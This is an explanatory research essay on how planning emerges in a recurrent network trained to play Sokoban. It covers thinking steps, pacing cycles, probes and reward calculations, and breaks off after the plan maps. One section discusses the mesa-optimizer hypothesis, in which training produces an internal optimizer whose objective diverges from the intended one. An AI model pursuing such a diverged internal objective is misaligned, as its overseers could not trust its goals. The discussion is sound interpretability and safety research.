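# How planning emerges during training in Sokoban, chess and maze-solving networks

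## What it means for a game-playing network to plan, and how to date its appearance

A neural network can learn to play a game well without anyone writing down how. Researchers let it act in many positions and adjust its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, to make actions that led to reward more likely. Such networks play chess, Go and various puzzles, and some of their moves make sense only because of what happens a dozen moves later. Does a network choose these moves by working out what follows, or by applying many rules of thumb learned in training?

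An agent's moves alone do not show whether it plans. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless measures planning by behaviour, proposing that an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute. Guez, Mirza and colleagues ignore the network's inner workings because a network might learn to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, and they think it would be odd for a definition to exclude it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) object that some other mechanism could produce the same behaviour in the particular games studied. They set three conditions on the agent's inner workings: it must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate those plans by predicting their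 consequences; and the plans must influence what it does.

These conditions are looser than the usual ones in reinforcement learning, where planning requires an explicit world model, a component that predicts how the game will respond to an action. Bush and colleagues accept any means of prediction. Their condition on evaluation is the hardest to check, and their evidence for it consists largely of examples in which a plan changes after running into an obstacle.

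### Sokoban and one small position

Much of the work on this question uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The agent moves up, down, left or right. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, because the agent would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A single careless push can therefore make a level unsolvable many moves before this becomes apparent. The general puzzle is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

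The standard levels come from Boxoban, a collection released by Guez and colleagues. Each level has four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playing area. The "unfiltered" training set has 900,000 levels. The "medium" set contains levels that a small network failed to solve in ten attempts when its memory was wiped before every action. The "hard" set contains 3,332 levels that a larger network failed to solve with its memory intact. A player earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for each step (0.01 in their version). An attempt ends after about 120 steps.

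The small level below follows the pattern of a set of test levels that Bush and colleagues built. @ is the agent, A and B are the boxes, 1 and 2 are the targets, and # is a wall.

```
##########
#   ######
# @A1  B2#
#   ######
#   ######
##########
```

Pushing A right puts it on target 1 immediately but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach B. Pushing A up traps it in a corner. Only pushing A down keeps the level solvable. The full solution takes nineteen moves, in which the agent walks round A, pushes it down one square, goes along the corridor to put B on target 2, comes back, pushes A back up and then pushes it right.

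A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the present position to a move without working out what follows. One example is "if a box stands beside an empty target, push it on", which loses here. Another is "keep boxes out of a corridor mouth while a target beyond it is empty", which avoids the trap without any foresight. Look-ahead means using information about a specific future move to choose the present one. A network looks ahead here if its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a position) encode that the agent will soon step onto the corridor mouth, and if that information prevents the push to the right. The network need not have considered anything else. Search is a procedure that generates several continuations, such as one for each possible push of A, and compares them.

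Planning requires more than look-ahead, since the network must form a sequence of actions, predict where it leads and use that prediction to choose what to do. It is less clear whether planning also requires search. A network might sketch one route, detect that the corridor is blocked and redraw the route, without ever considering more than one candidate at a time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish planning from search in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They conclude that their network has a plan which drives its actions and, with low confidence, that it does not search, because they found no comparison of values between rival plans. Bush and colleagues, who studied a network of the same design, see a strong resemblance to a search that runs forward from boxes and backward from targets. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since whether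 repeatedly revising a single plan counts as search depends on how much side-by-side comparison the definition requires.

### The network

Both groups studied the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced. For every action it runs through the same steps.

An encoder made of convolutional layers, which apply one small filter at every square, turns the board into a grid of numbers that preserves the board's layout. The grid then goes to a stack of ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a unit with a memory, and it has gates, values between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep, how much new material to write and how much to pass on. If *c* is the memory and *h* the output, one update is

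*c*(new) = *f* ⊙ *c*(old) + *i* ⊙ *u*,  *h* = *o* ⊙ tanh(*c*(new)),

where *f*, *i* and *o* are the gates, *u* is the candidate new material and ⊙ multiplies number by number. The "Conv" in the name means that the memory is itself a grid, with 32 numbers, or channels, for each square, and that each update draws on a small neighbourhood of squares.

The whole stack then runs again on the same input. One pass is a tick. DRC(D,N) has D layers and makes N ticks per action, so DRC(3,3), the version in most of the studies, applies nine layers in sequence before each move. With *s* for the combined memory of all layers and *x* for the encoded board, three ticks amount to

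*s*(now) = F(F(F(*s*(before), *x*), *x*), *x*).

The last layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick. Each layer also receives a pooled summary of the entire board, so information does not have to move across the grid one square at a time. After the final tick, a small fully connected network outputs a probability for each action (the policy head) and a prediction of the reward still to come (the value head).

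The memory does not reset between actions, so the agent can keep a route that is half complete at its first move and extend it at the second. For the same reason, researchers can hold the agent still for a few "thinking steps" at the start of a level while only the memory updates, which lets DRC agents solve more levels.

The DRC's grid-shaped memory makes it unusually easy to inspect, because the numbers at each position mostly represent information about the matching square of the board. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) uses this property to trace the plan in a DRC(3,3) to individual channels and weights. The same property may make the DRC unusually good at planning in Sokoban. In *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of his group's work, Bush suggests that the memory serves as an implicit model of the game, which can represent future moves and their effects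 on the boxes but doesn't capture the full dynamics. He also grants that the design suits a puzzle whose rules operate from one square to the next. The Sokoban results may therefore not carry over to other networks.

### Training with and without search

The DRC learns by model-free reinforcement learning: training from reward alone, with no built-in model of the game and no built-in search. At each step the eventual return is the sum of later rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. The training rule changes the weights in proportion to

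(*g* − *v*) ∇ log π(*a*),

where *g* is an estimate of the return, *v* the value head's prediction and π(*a*) the probability that the policy head gave to the action taken. If things turned out better than predicted, the action becomes more likely; if worse, less likely. Nothing in the rule refers to a plan.

Discounted rewards can still favour planning ahead. With the rewards and discount factor (γ = 0.97) used by Guez and colleagues, the nineteen-move solution of the miniature is worth about 7.0 points at the start, while pushing a box onto target 1 immediately and then walking aimlessly until time runs out is worth about 0.7. Early in training, however, a network will reach the one-move reward by chance far more often than the nineteen-move one, so it will probably learn the greedy rule first.

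AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, and Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source engine, combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The search repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position. At each step it favors moves that the policy head rates as probable, that have turned out well so far or that it has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new position, the value head predicts the result of the game, and the search uses this prediction to update its estimate of each move along the line. After many repetitions, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. During training, the policy head is trained to predict the visit counts, and the value head is trained to predict the result of the game.

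An engine with MCTS plans because programmers wrote its search and supplied the rules. The open question is whether its network alone already uses information about later moves in the single pass that produces a policy and a value, before any search begins.

### Reading a network at different points of training

To tell when an ability appeared, researchers need checkpoints from before and after. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved at one point in training. Bush and colleagues saved one every million environment steps (actions taken by the agent in the game) for the first 50 million steps of a 250-million-step run. At that spacing, a change that took half a million steps would look instantaneous. If only the final weights survive, researchers cannot recover the order in which the parts of the ability developed.

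A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen concept from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues use probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box will next leave it and the direction from which the agent will next enter it. The possible answers are the four directions and "never". Their simplest probe takes the network's 32 activations *g* at that square and computes a score *w*ₖ · *g* for each answer *k*, using 160 weights in total. A classifier this small has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself, and comparing it with a probe trained on the raw board shows how much the network contributes. They must train a new probe at every checkpoint because the correct answers change as the agent's behavior changes.

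A successful probe shows that information is present, and the network may still make no use of it. For that reason researchers turn to causal interventions: they change an activation or a weight and observe whether behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues add the probe's own vector to the memory at a chosen square,

*g*(new) = *g* + *w*ₖ,

which pushes the network towards representing answer *k* there. In the miniature one would write "the agent enters here, moving right" at the corridor mouth. If the network relies on that representation, it should stop pushing A into the gap. Interventions of this sort did allow their trained agent to solve corridor levels that it otherwise failed, although the effect depended on the layer. As a control they repeat each experiment with vectors from untrained probes. Taufeeque and colleagues build both tests into a definition: a network causally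 represents a plan if a simple model can read future actions from its state, and if editing the state changes those actions to match.

With these tools, one could date the start of planning to any of four points in training: when a probe can first decode future moves, when altering the decoded plan first changes behaviour, when extra computation before the first move first raises the share of levels solved, or when performance starts to rise sharply.

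The four markers need not appear at the same time. Future moves could be decodable before the policy head uses them. Extra computation might not help a network that already plans well within its usual three ticks, or it might help for reasons other than planning, such as giving the memory time to settle after a reset. Performance is the weakest marker, because it doesn't show how much of an improvement came from planning and how much from better rules of thumb. After 20 million steps, the DRC(3,3) of Guez and colleagues solved 80% of unseen unfiltered levels and a plain convolutional network solved 25%; after a billion steps, they solved 99% and 92%. The plan's effect on behaviour is closest to what the word "planning" means, but dating it requires repeating the interventions at successive checkpoints.

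### Why the timing matters

Much of the interest in when planning appears comes from a hypothesis about AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible weights. They worried that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which they called a mesa-optimizer. Its internal objective would be whatever had led to good scores in training, and could diverge from the intended one in new circumstances.

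They offered a toy model of when this would pay. Suppose that the task has *N* different instances, each needing its own policy, and that training has a budget *P* of optimization, measured in bits. The network can do *x* bits of optimization for itself on each instance, at a cost to training of *f*(*x*). Whatever remains of the budget goes into tuned heuristics, spread over all the instances, so that each instance receives

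(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

If *f* is smooth and the budget large enough, this is greatest where *f*′(*x*) = *N*. Internal search is worth extending until one more bit of it uses as much of the budget as one more bit of tuning for every instance. That point comes later when the task is more varied. Sokoban, with its 900,000 training levels, seems likely to encourage search, but the effect must be weaker than that number implies because the levels share a lot of structure. For example, a rule about corners works in all of them.

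A network that plans in Sokoban would not necessarily be a mesa-optimizer, because a mesa-optimizer must also score its options against an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to find a value attached to each plan, but did not succeed. Researchers can use Sokoban to test a condition missing from the toy model, which Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network through small local changes, so it can reach a planner only along a path where performance rises more or less all the way. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a search algorithm might need much of its machinery in place before any of it improved performance.

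That suspicion can be tested in Sokoban. If a planned route of only two squares already prevents some fatal pushes, each added square earns reward, and the decoded plans should lengthen gradually from early in training as the score rises. If routes are useless until the network can also detect that one is blocked, we would expect a long period of heuristic play followed by a sudden jump.

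## The benefit of extra thinking time over two billion training steps

Guez and colleagues tested whether extra computing time improves play by giving fully trained DRC agents up to ten thinking steps at the start of each level. They tested five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, and the share of levels solved rose by about five percentage points. The networks had trained only on the easier unfiltered levels.

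Guez and colleagues ran the same test on a plain LSTM, whose memory has no grid layout, and found no such improvement. This is weak evidence against the idea that extra steps merely let the memory settle after a reset. Plain LSTMs play Sokoban much worse than the DRC. One with three layers and three ticks solved only 74% of unfiltered levels after a billion training steps. Most medium levels may have been too hard for the plain LSTM even with extra time.

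Bush and colleagues saw the same benefit in the agent whose plans they decoded when they gave it up to five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels. Like Guez and colleagues, they tested the agent only after training, so their results cannot show when in training the benefit appeared.

### Following the benefit through training

In *Trained learned planners* (2024), Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave released networks from a replication that tracked the benefit of extra thinking time over a whole training run. They presented the work at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. A larger group then expanded it into the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, which has gone through revisions.

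Their DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million weights. They trained it on the unfiltered levels for 2.003 billion environment steps, with 391,200 weight updates that each used 20 steps from each of 256 copies of the game. The rewards were those of Guez and colleagues, except that the penalty for each step was 0.1 instead of 0.01. For comparison they trained a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with 3.07 million weights and no memory, so it cannot use thinking steps. They evaluated the networks on separate levels: 1,000 unfiltered, 50,000 medium and about 3,400 hard.

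The original results were difficult to reproduce. An earlier attempt by another group had produced a DRC(3,3) that learned considerably more slowly and peaked lower. Taufeeque and colleagues matched the published learning curves for the DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, but their runs varied more and their scores oscillated during training. They trained each architecture five times with different random seeds and chose one run of each for the main results. The DRC they released as the best of its type is only one of five runs, and the other four may have developed on a different schedule.

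They define the planning effect at a point *t* in training as

*E*(*t*) = *S*₈(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*),

where *S*₈ is the share of levels solved with eight thinking steps and *S*₀ the share solved with none. They plot this curve without printing its values, but they do give enough figures for a nearly identical subtraction at the end of training. The finished network solves 76.6% of medium levels without thinking steps. Six thinking steps raise this to 81.3%, so the effect is 81.3 − 76.6 = 4.7 percentage points, or about 2,350 of the 50,000 levels. Six steps give the largest gain, and the solve rate slips slightly as the number goes up to 16.

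The subtraction gives a net figure, because thinking steps help the agent solve some levels it would otherwise fail but can also make it fail levels it would otherwise solve. For example, the network solves one larger puzzle with 0 to 16 thinking steps but not with 32 or more. A planning effect of 4.7 points could mean that the agent gained 5% of levels and lost almost none, or that it gained 10% and lost about 5%.

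Most of the planning effect appeared within the first 70 million steps. In their 2024 text, Taufeeque and colleagues write that it then kept increasing on hard levels and decreased on medium ones. In a later revision, they write that it grew a little more until 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Both versions include the early rise and the decline on medium levels, but the continuing rise on hard levels is less certain.

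### Which levels thinking steps rescue

To find out what the rescued levels had in common, Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by the number of thinking steps at which the network first solved them. They then computed the shortest solution to each level with A*, a standard search algorithm that explores promising positions first. This took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level. Levels that needed more thinking had longer shortest solutions, but A* did not have to examine more positions to solve them.

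If the network compared alternatives much as A* does, it should need the most thinking time on levels with the most alternatives to examine. A dependence on route length fits better with a process that extends one route bit by bit, since longer routes would take longer to complete. The comparison is only suggestive, because the number of positions A* examines also depends on how it estimates the remaining distance (here, by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target).

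The agent solves one level only when given thinking steps. Without them, it pushes box C one square to the right and then blocks the way for box B while trying to put box A on its target. After six thinking steps, it puts A on its target first, which leaves room for B and then C. In another level, which the agent solves either way, six thinking steps stop it from wandering back and forth before it touches a box. In a third, it also succeeds either way, but thinking leads it to a slower solution with needless backtracking.

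Taufeeque and colleagues compared when the agent places each box in levels that the network fails without thinking steps but solves after six. Without the thinking steps, the agent puts its first box on a target about four steps earlier on average, and it also places the second and third boxes sooner. They conclude that the network is greedy by default and that more computation makes it give up early rewards for a better result later.

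The training reward favors greedy play. With a discount factor of 0.97, the one point for placing a box shrinks to 0.74 if the agent places it ten steps later, and each extra step needed to finish the level subtracts another 0.1. Because quick placement usually earns more reward, a network that is unsure whether a push is safe may do well on average by making it. Its failures on such levels without thinking steps may reflect a reasonable preference for speed as much as an inability to find the solution.

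The forced wait could explain some of the delay in placing boxes, because an agent that cannot move for six steps cannot make a fatal push during them. Taufeeque and colleagues accept this but point out that, even without thinking steps, the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box. Many of the harmful placements must therefore happen after the wait would have ended.

The choice of levels also exaggerates the contrast. Selecting levels that the agent fails without extra thinking time and solves with it favours levels where the agent would otherwise make an early mistake, and placing a box too soon is one of the most common early mistakes. Over all levels, the average times for the first three boxes hardly change. The evidence supports the narrower claim that acting too hastily is a common reason for failure on levels the agent solves only with extra thinking time.

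*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) also reports that, after thinking, the agent places the fourth box sooner on these levels. This result deserves less weight than the delay to the first three boxes, because the fourth box's timing is hardly comparable between failed and successful attempts. An attempt succeeds as soon as all four boxes are on targets, so a failed attempt either never places the fourth box or places it after taking another one off.

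Larger puzzles give a rougher idea of how much extra thinking time can help the network. Its output layer accepts only 10×10 boards, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with small probes that read the next move from the memory grid. On most collections of human-made levels, two to four thinking steps helped, but more did not help further. In a collection made for children, two steps raised the number solved from 53 to 57 out of 61. In XSokoban, a much harder collection of 40 levels, the network solved one level without thinking steps and needed 128 to solve a second. These results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the comparison uses whichever number of steps worked best for each collection.

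### Why the effect shrinks on medium levels

At the end of training, extra thinking time still adds 4.7 points on medium levels, about as much as Guez and colleagues found. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore overstate the decline when they write at one point of the planning effect "disappearing" on these levels. The partial decline still needs explaining, but it need not mean that the network plans less.

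As the network improves, thinking has fewer failures left to correct. The solve rate is nowhere near its limit, since 23.4% of medium levels remain unsolved without thinking steps. Even so, the shrinking number of failures could account for much of the decline. At the end of training, six thinking steps correct a net 4.7 out of 23.4 points of failure, or about a fifth. Suppose that they had always corrected the same share. The effect would then have fallen as follows:

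| Training steps | Medium levels solved without thinking | Medium levels unsolved | Effect if thinking always corrects the same share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 47.9% | 52.1% | 10.5 points |
| 500 million | 66.6% | 33.4% | 6.7 points |
| 1 billion | 70.4% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| 2 billion | 76.6% | 23.4% | 4.7 points |

The solve rates are measured, but the effects in the last column are calculated by assuming that thinking corrects a constant share of failures. The planning effect could therefore fall by more than half even if that share stayed the same.

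A constant share cannot explain why the effect would rise on hard levels, where the number of failures presumably also falls during training. A slightly different assumption covers both sets. Suppose that each level has a difficulty, that the network solves every level up to difficulty *θ*, and that thinking extends its reach by a fixed amount *b*. If *F*(*θ*) is the share of levels no harder than *θ*, the planning effect is

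*F*(*θ* + *b*) − *F*(*θ*),

which is the share of levels just beyond the network's unaided reach. Training increases *θ*. Once the network has mastered the bulk of the medium levels, fewer of them lie just beyond its reach and the effect falls. On the hard set, most levels begin far beyond its reach, and more of them come within range of a little extra thinking as *θ* increases. The two curves can therefore move in opposite directions while *b*, the amount by which thinking extends the network's ability, stays the same.

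Researchers could test this by selecting, at each checkpoint, the levels that the agent solves about half the time without thinking steps, then measuring on fresh attempts how much eight thinking steps raise that rate. The agent samples its moves from the policy head's probabilities, so it may solve a level on some attempts and fail on others. If the gain stayed the same throughout training, the decline on medium levels would come from the changing number of borderline levels. If the gain fell, the way the network uses extra time must have changed.

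The network may have learned to plan faster during training. Eight thinking steps give a DRC(3,3) 24 extra ticks. A plan that needed most of these early in training might later be complete within the three ticks before the first move. Planning still takes time in the finished network, where plans decoded from the memory become more accurate over several thinking steps. Comparing how quickly the decoded plan stops changing on the same levels at early and late checkpoints would show whether planning became faster.

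The network might instead have learned heuristics that make planning unnecessary on many medium levels. The ResNet carries nothing over from one action to the next, yet its solve rate on medium levels rose from 18.6% at 100 million steps to 59.4% at two billion. That rise could have come from better heuristics or from better planning within a single pass. Researchers could distinguish faster planning from heuristics that replace it by writing a different route into the DRC's memory at successive checkpoints. The DRC would follow the altered route as readily as before if it had only become faster at planning, but would ignore it more often if it relied increasingly on heuristics.

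Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a third kind of change, in which the network learns better rules for when to act greedily and when to take more time. Their agent sometimes walks in a harmless circle before touching a box, which uses a few steps but gives it extra computation. If it learned to do this on the medium levels that required it, forced thinking steps would duplicate time the agent already took. The number of circles on medium levels should then rise as the planning effect falls. The effect would also be a poor measure of planning, because an agent that already took as much time as it needed would gain nothing from more.

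Late in training, extra thinking time may also turn as many failures on medium levels into successes as before, but turn more successes into failures. Counting these two changes separately at each checkpoint would test this. The best explanation to start with is the change in the number of borderline levels. The solve rate on medium levels rose by nearly 29 points between 100 million and two billion steps, so some effect of this kind is very likely, whereas the other explanations require changes inside the network that the planning-effect curve cannot show.

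### How suddenly the effect appears

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the initial rise as steep, but the earliest point they give for it is 70 million steps, or 3.5% of the run. On a plot ten centimetres wide, this period takes up only 3.5 millimetres, so almost any increase within it would look like a jump. But the network received about 13,700 weight updates in that time, and checkpoints as closely spaced as those of Bush and colleagues could have shown such a rise spread over dozens of measurements.

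The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, adds to the contrast between early and late training. It fell linearly to a hundredth of its initial value by the end of training, and at 70 million steps it was still at about 97% of that value. Any ability would therefore have changed more slowly late in the run, whether or not it had reached a natural limit.

The planning effect is also a poor detector of planning early in training. A network that has barely begun to learn solves almost no medium levels with or without thinking steps, so the measured effect is near zero. By 100 million training steps, the DRC solved 47.9% of medium levels without thinking steps. Thinking steps could make a visible difference only after many of these levels had come within its reach, so part of the steep rise in the effect may reflect the steep rise in general ability. The network could have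 begun to form short plans on easier levels well before then without changing the curve for medium levels.

Unfiltered levels would be a better test for this early period. The DRC(3,3) of Guez and colleagues solved most of them after 20 million steps, so earlier checkpoints should solve many of them only some of the time. By 100 million steps the replication's network solved 95.4% of them, so medium levels become more informative because extra thinking has more room to help.

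Anyone with enough computing power can attempt this measurement, because FAR AI, the research organisation behind the replication, has published the saved checkpoints of five DRC(3,3) training runs in its *learned-planner* repository. Evaluating every saved early checkpoint from all five runs would show how long the rise takes and whether it begins at a similar point in each.

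## Why a Sokoban agent learns to pace before it acts

The fully trained DRC(3,3) sometimes spends the first few moves of a level walking away from a box and back, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. The board ends up unchanged, but the network's memory goes through three more ticks per step, just as it would during forced thinking steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues count any cycle in the sequence of game states as pacing. A cycle is complete when the agent and all the boxes are back where they were at an earlier step. The agent usually completes a cycle without pushing a box, because returning a box requires walking around to its far side and pushing it back. The shortest cycle is one step out and one step back.

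*Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), an early version of the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, reports 13,702 cycles on medium levels after merging those that revisit the same states. If the run covered all 50,000 levels, that is about 27 cycles per 100 levels, and roughly 73% or more of the levels had none. Most cycles begin early. The slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, give a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3, so a minority must begin much later. The cycles vary in length, but the paper shows their lengths only in a histogram and gives no average.

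### Replacing a cycle with a wait

Walking around reveals nothing new in Sokoban, because the agent sees the whole board from the start. If the cycles are useful, the benefit probably comes from the extra passes through the network. In that case, an agent given those passes while standing still should no longer need to cycle.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested this by making the agent wait for *N* thinking steps when it was about to begin a cycle of *N* steps, then letting it act. In 86.74% of cases no cycle began immediately after the wait, and in 82.39% none began during the next *N* steps. Taufeeque and colleagues say that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared", which slightly overstates the result. For a two-step cycle, the test would miss a cycle that began on the third step after the wait.

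The agent's later moves are more convincing evidence that standing still usually had the same effect as walking the cycle. In at least 60% of levels, it passed through exactly the same states for at least 30 steps after the wait as it had after the real cycle. Thirty steps is the median solution length on the unfiltered training levels.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also gave the agent six thinking steps at the start of each level, which removed about 75% of the cycles that would have begun within the first five steps. This result alone could reflect the memory settling after its reset. That explanation fits the replacement test less well, because the test includes cycles from the middle of levels, when the memory has been running for some time.

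Chance may account for some of the 82%. An agent that samples its moves will not repeat every accidental cycle on a second attempt, even without thinking steps. Rerunning the game from the same points without those steps would show how many cycles disappear by chance. The long stretches of identical play suggest that chance has a fairly small role.

The test also doesn't show whether the network uses the extra computation to plan. A reader of the post by Taufeeque and colleagues asked whether the network might instead be extracting more complex features from the position, as a deeper network without memory could. Waiting would replace a cycle equally well in either case.

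The remaining 18% of cycles probably have several causes. In some, *N* steps may have been too few for the agent to complete a plan. Others may be mistakes. In one level, the agent puts a box on a target, removes it, puts a second box on the same target and repeats this indefinitely. In later revisions of their paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compare this to Sussman's anomaly, a known weakness of planning programs that pursue one goal at a time without interleaving the steps for different goals. More time clearly does not help in such levels, though they are rare.

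The revisions also cover the smaller DRC(1,1), which paces at the start of levels too. Thinking steps remove just over 60% of its cycles, and the paper suggests that this share is lower because more of the cycles are accidental. Alternatively, the network may have had too few thinking steps. Each step involves one layer pass in DRC(1,1) and nine in DRC(3,3), so the smaller network may need many more steps to complete a plan.

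### What a cycle costs and what it must earn

Solving a level earns 10 points, and a cycle of *N* steps costs 0.1*N*. If the cycle raises the chance of solving the level by Δ, it breaks even when

10Δ = 0.1*N*, or Δ = *N*/100.

A four-step cycle costs 0.4 points, so it must raise the chance of success by 4 percentage points.

By this measure, pacing on every medium level would lower the agent's return. Six thinking steps raised the solve rate by 4.7 percentage points without any penalty, but six steps of walking would reduce the return by 0.6 points, and the solve rate would have to rise by 6 percentage points to make up for that. Pacing therefore helps only if the agent does it selectively or if it also shortens the solution that follows. Six thinking steps did increase the agent's return on 19% of medium levels that it solved either way, and reduced it on 5%. But part of that gain must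 come from the agent no longer pacing, so it overstates how many steps a pacing cycle would save.

Discounting means pacing must raise the chance of success by more to be worthwhile. Suppose the solution takes 30 moves once the agent starts on it. With the discount factor of 0.97, the 10 points are worth 10 × 0.97³⁰ ≈ 4.0 if it starts immediately, and 10 × 0.97³⁴ ≈ 3.55 if it first walks a four-step cycle. The penalty for the cycle barely changes, from 0.40 to 0.38. The break-even rise becomes 0.38/3.55, or about 11 percentage points, without counting the value lost by delaying successes that would have come anyway.

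The time limit partly offsets the penalties from pacing. In training, a level resets after 91 to 120 steps, and an agent that fails receives the step penalty until then. Solving the level therefore avoids further penalties as well as earning the bonus. Pacing adds no penalties to an attempt that would fail anyway, because that attempt would run until the reset either way.

With a limit of 105 steps, and counting only the bonus and the step penalties, the discounted return is about 2.01 for an immediate solution, 1.40 for a solution after a four-step cycle and −3.20 for a failure. If *p* is the chance of solving the level without the cycle, pacing breaks even when

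Δ × (1.40 + 3.20) = *p* × (2.01 − 1.40), or Δ ≈ 0.13*p*.

| Chance of solving without the cycle | Rise needed to break even | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 points | 75 points |
| 50% | 7 points | 50 points |
| 75% | 10 points | 25 points |
| 90% | 12 points | 10 points |

Under these assumptions, a four-step cycle cannot increase the agent's expected return on a level it already solves more than about 88% of the time, even if pacing guarantees success. The exact threshold depends on the length of the solution. Including the rewards for placing boxes would make pacing less worthwhile, since a cycle delays those rewards too.

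By the end of training, the agent solved 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels, so late in training pacing can have increased its reward on only a small minority of difficult levels. Earlier, when the agent failed more often, pacing could have helped on many more. These incentives favour a habit that is fairly general at first and later limited to hard levels. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate that pacing developed in much this way.

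### How the plan changes during a cycle

If cycles give the agent time to plan, the plan in its memory should improve while it walks. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues test this in later revisions of their paper, using a probe that reads the future direction of each box from the memory. They score the probe's predictions with F1, which is high only when the probe finds most of the true moves and predicts few false ones.

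On medium levels, the F1 score rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.84 points at the same time steps in levels where the agent was not in a cycle. Because the time steps were matched, the faster improvement is not simply due to cycles and rapid planning both tending to occur early.

The levels may still differ. An agent that starts pacing probably has a less complete plan than one that walks straight to a box, so its plan has more room to improve. Comparing steps where the plans start out equally accurate would remove this difference.

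The F1 score also measures how closely the plan matches what the agent goes on to do, which may not be a good solution. A rising score shows that the plan is approaching its final form. That would happen if the agent were working out how to avoid a trap, or if it were slowly choosing between two equally good routes.

The network extends its planned routes at every tick, so the plan also improves during ordinary steps. Walking to the first box therefore gives the network some time to plan without adding steps. A cycle is most useful when the agent has already reached a box and the next push might be impossible to undo.

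### Pacing as leftover indecision

The agent might walk in cycles because its memory holds two competing routes whose relative strength keeps changing. The extra computation would then be a helpful side effect. Later revisions of the paper by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe an example from a custom level with one box next to a target and two equally good paths. The agent takes three steps to the right, returns to its starting point and then goes left. It loses 0.6 points on the detour and gains nothing. When the researchers used a probe's vectors to write one of the paths into the memory, the agent followed that path without turning back.

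Indecision of this kind could also explain the result of the replacement test. If a few more ticks are enough for the agent to settle on one route, it would then make the same moves whether it spent those ticks walking or standing still.

The network doesn't seem to represent whether it is pacing, which fits this account. A probe trained to detect cycles reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting a cycle. But the test is incomplete, because the probes' training data left out the first five steps of each level, when more than half of all cycles begin. Pacing doesn't need its own signal to be useful, since it could occur whenever no push has enough support in the plan.

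Reward could have shaped the cycles even if they began as aimless movement. An untrained network moves more or less at random, and on open floor a random step has a one-in-four chance of undoing the one before. Training would then suppress cycles where they lowered the total reward and leave them where the extra computation was worth the delay. The trained agent would pace where it was useful without having had to discover pacing as a new behaviour.

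Taufeeque and colleagues state in their slides that the agent learned to pace during training to get extra computation. But they did not measure how often the agent moved in cycles at different checkpoints, so the training history of pacing is inferred from the incentives and the finished agent's behaviour. It is unknown whether pacing appeared before, after or together with the rise in the planning effect.

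To test whether pacing developed out of wandering, researchers would need to repeat the replacement test at every checkpoint and compare it with reruns that include no wait. Counting cycles at each checkpoint would not be enough, because an untrained network moves almost at random and would produce many of them. If pacing did develop out of wandering, the share of cycles that disappear only when the network is given a wait should grow during training. The memoryless ResNet could provide another baseline, because walking in a cycle cannot improve its next decision, so any cycles it makes must have some other cause.

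Researchers could test whether the trained agent needs its cycles by blocking any move that would complete one and making the agent take its next most probable action instead. If the cycles give the agent computation it needs, it should solve fewer of the levels on which it normally paces. If they are only indecision, it should solve about as many and finish them sooner.

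## When decodable plans appear in a Sokoban agent

Thinking steps and pacing are outward signs of planning. Bush and colleagues looked for the plan in the memory of a DRC(3,3), first in the fully trained agent and then at 50 points early in its training. They trained the agent on the unfiltered levels for 250 million environment steps, an eighth as many as Taufeeque and colleagues used. The trained agent solves 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels.

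### A plan stored square by square

A push in Sokoban changes only a few neighbouring squares, so Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent would store its plan as an entry for each square rather than as a list of moves. Their probes read two concepts at each square. *Agent Approach Direction* describes the agent's next step onto the square, and *Box Push Direction* describes the next push of a box off it. Each concept takes one of four directions, or "never" if no such step or push happens in the rest of the level.

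The maps below show both concepts before the first move of the nineteen-move solution to the small corridor level. Arrows give the direction of movement, and dots mean "never".

```
Agent Approach      Box Push
Direction           Direction

##########          ##########
#.^>######          #...######
#.<v>>>>.#          #..v...>.#
#.v^######          #..^######
#.v>######          #...######
##########          ##########
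```

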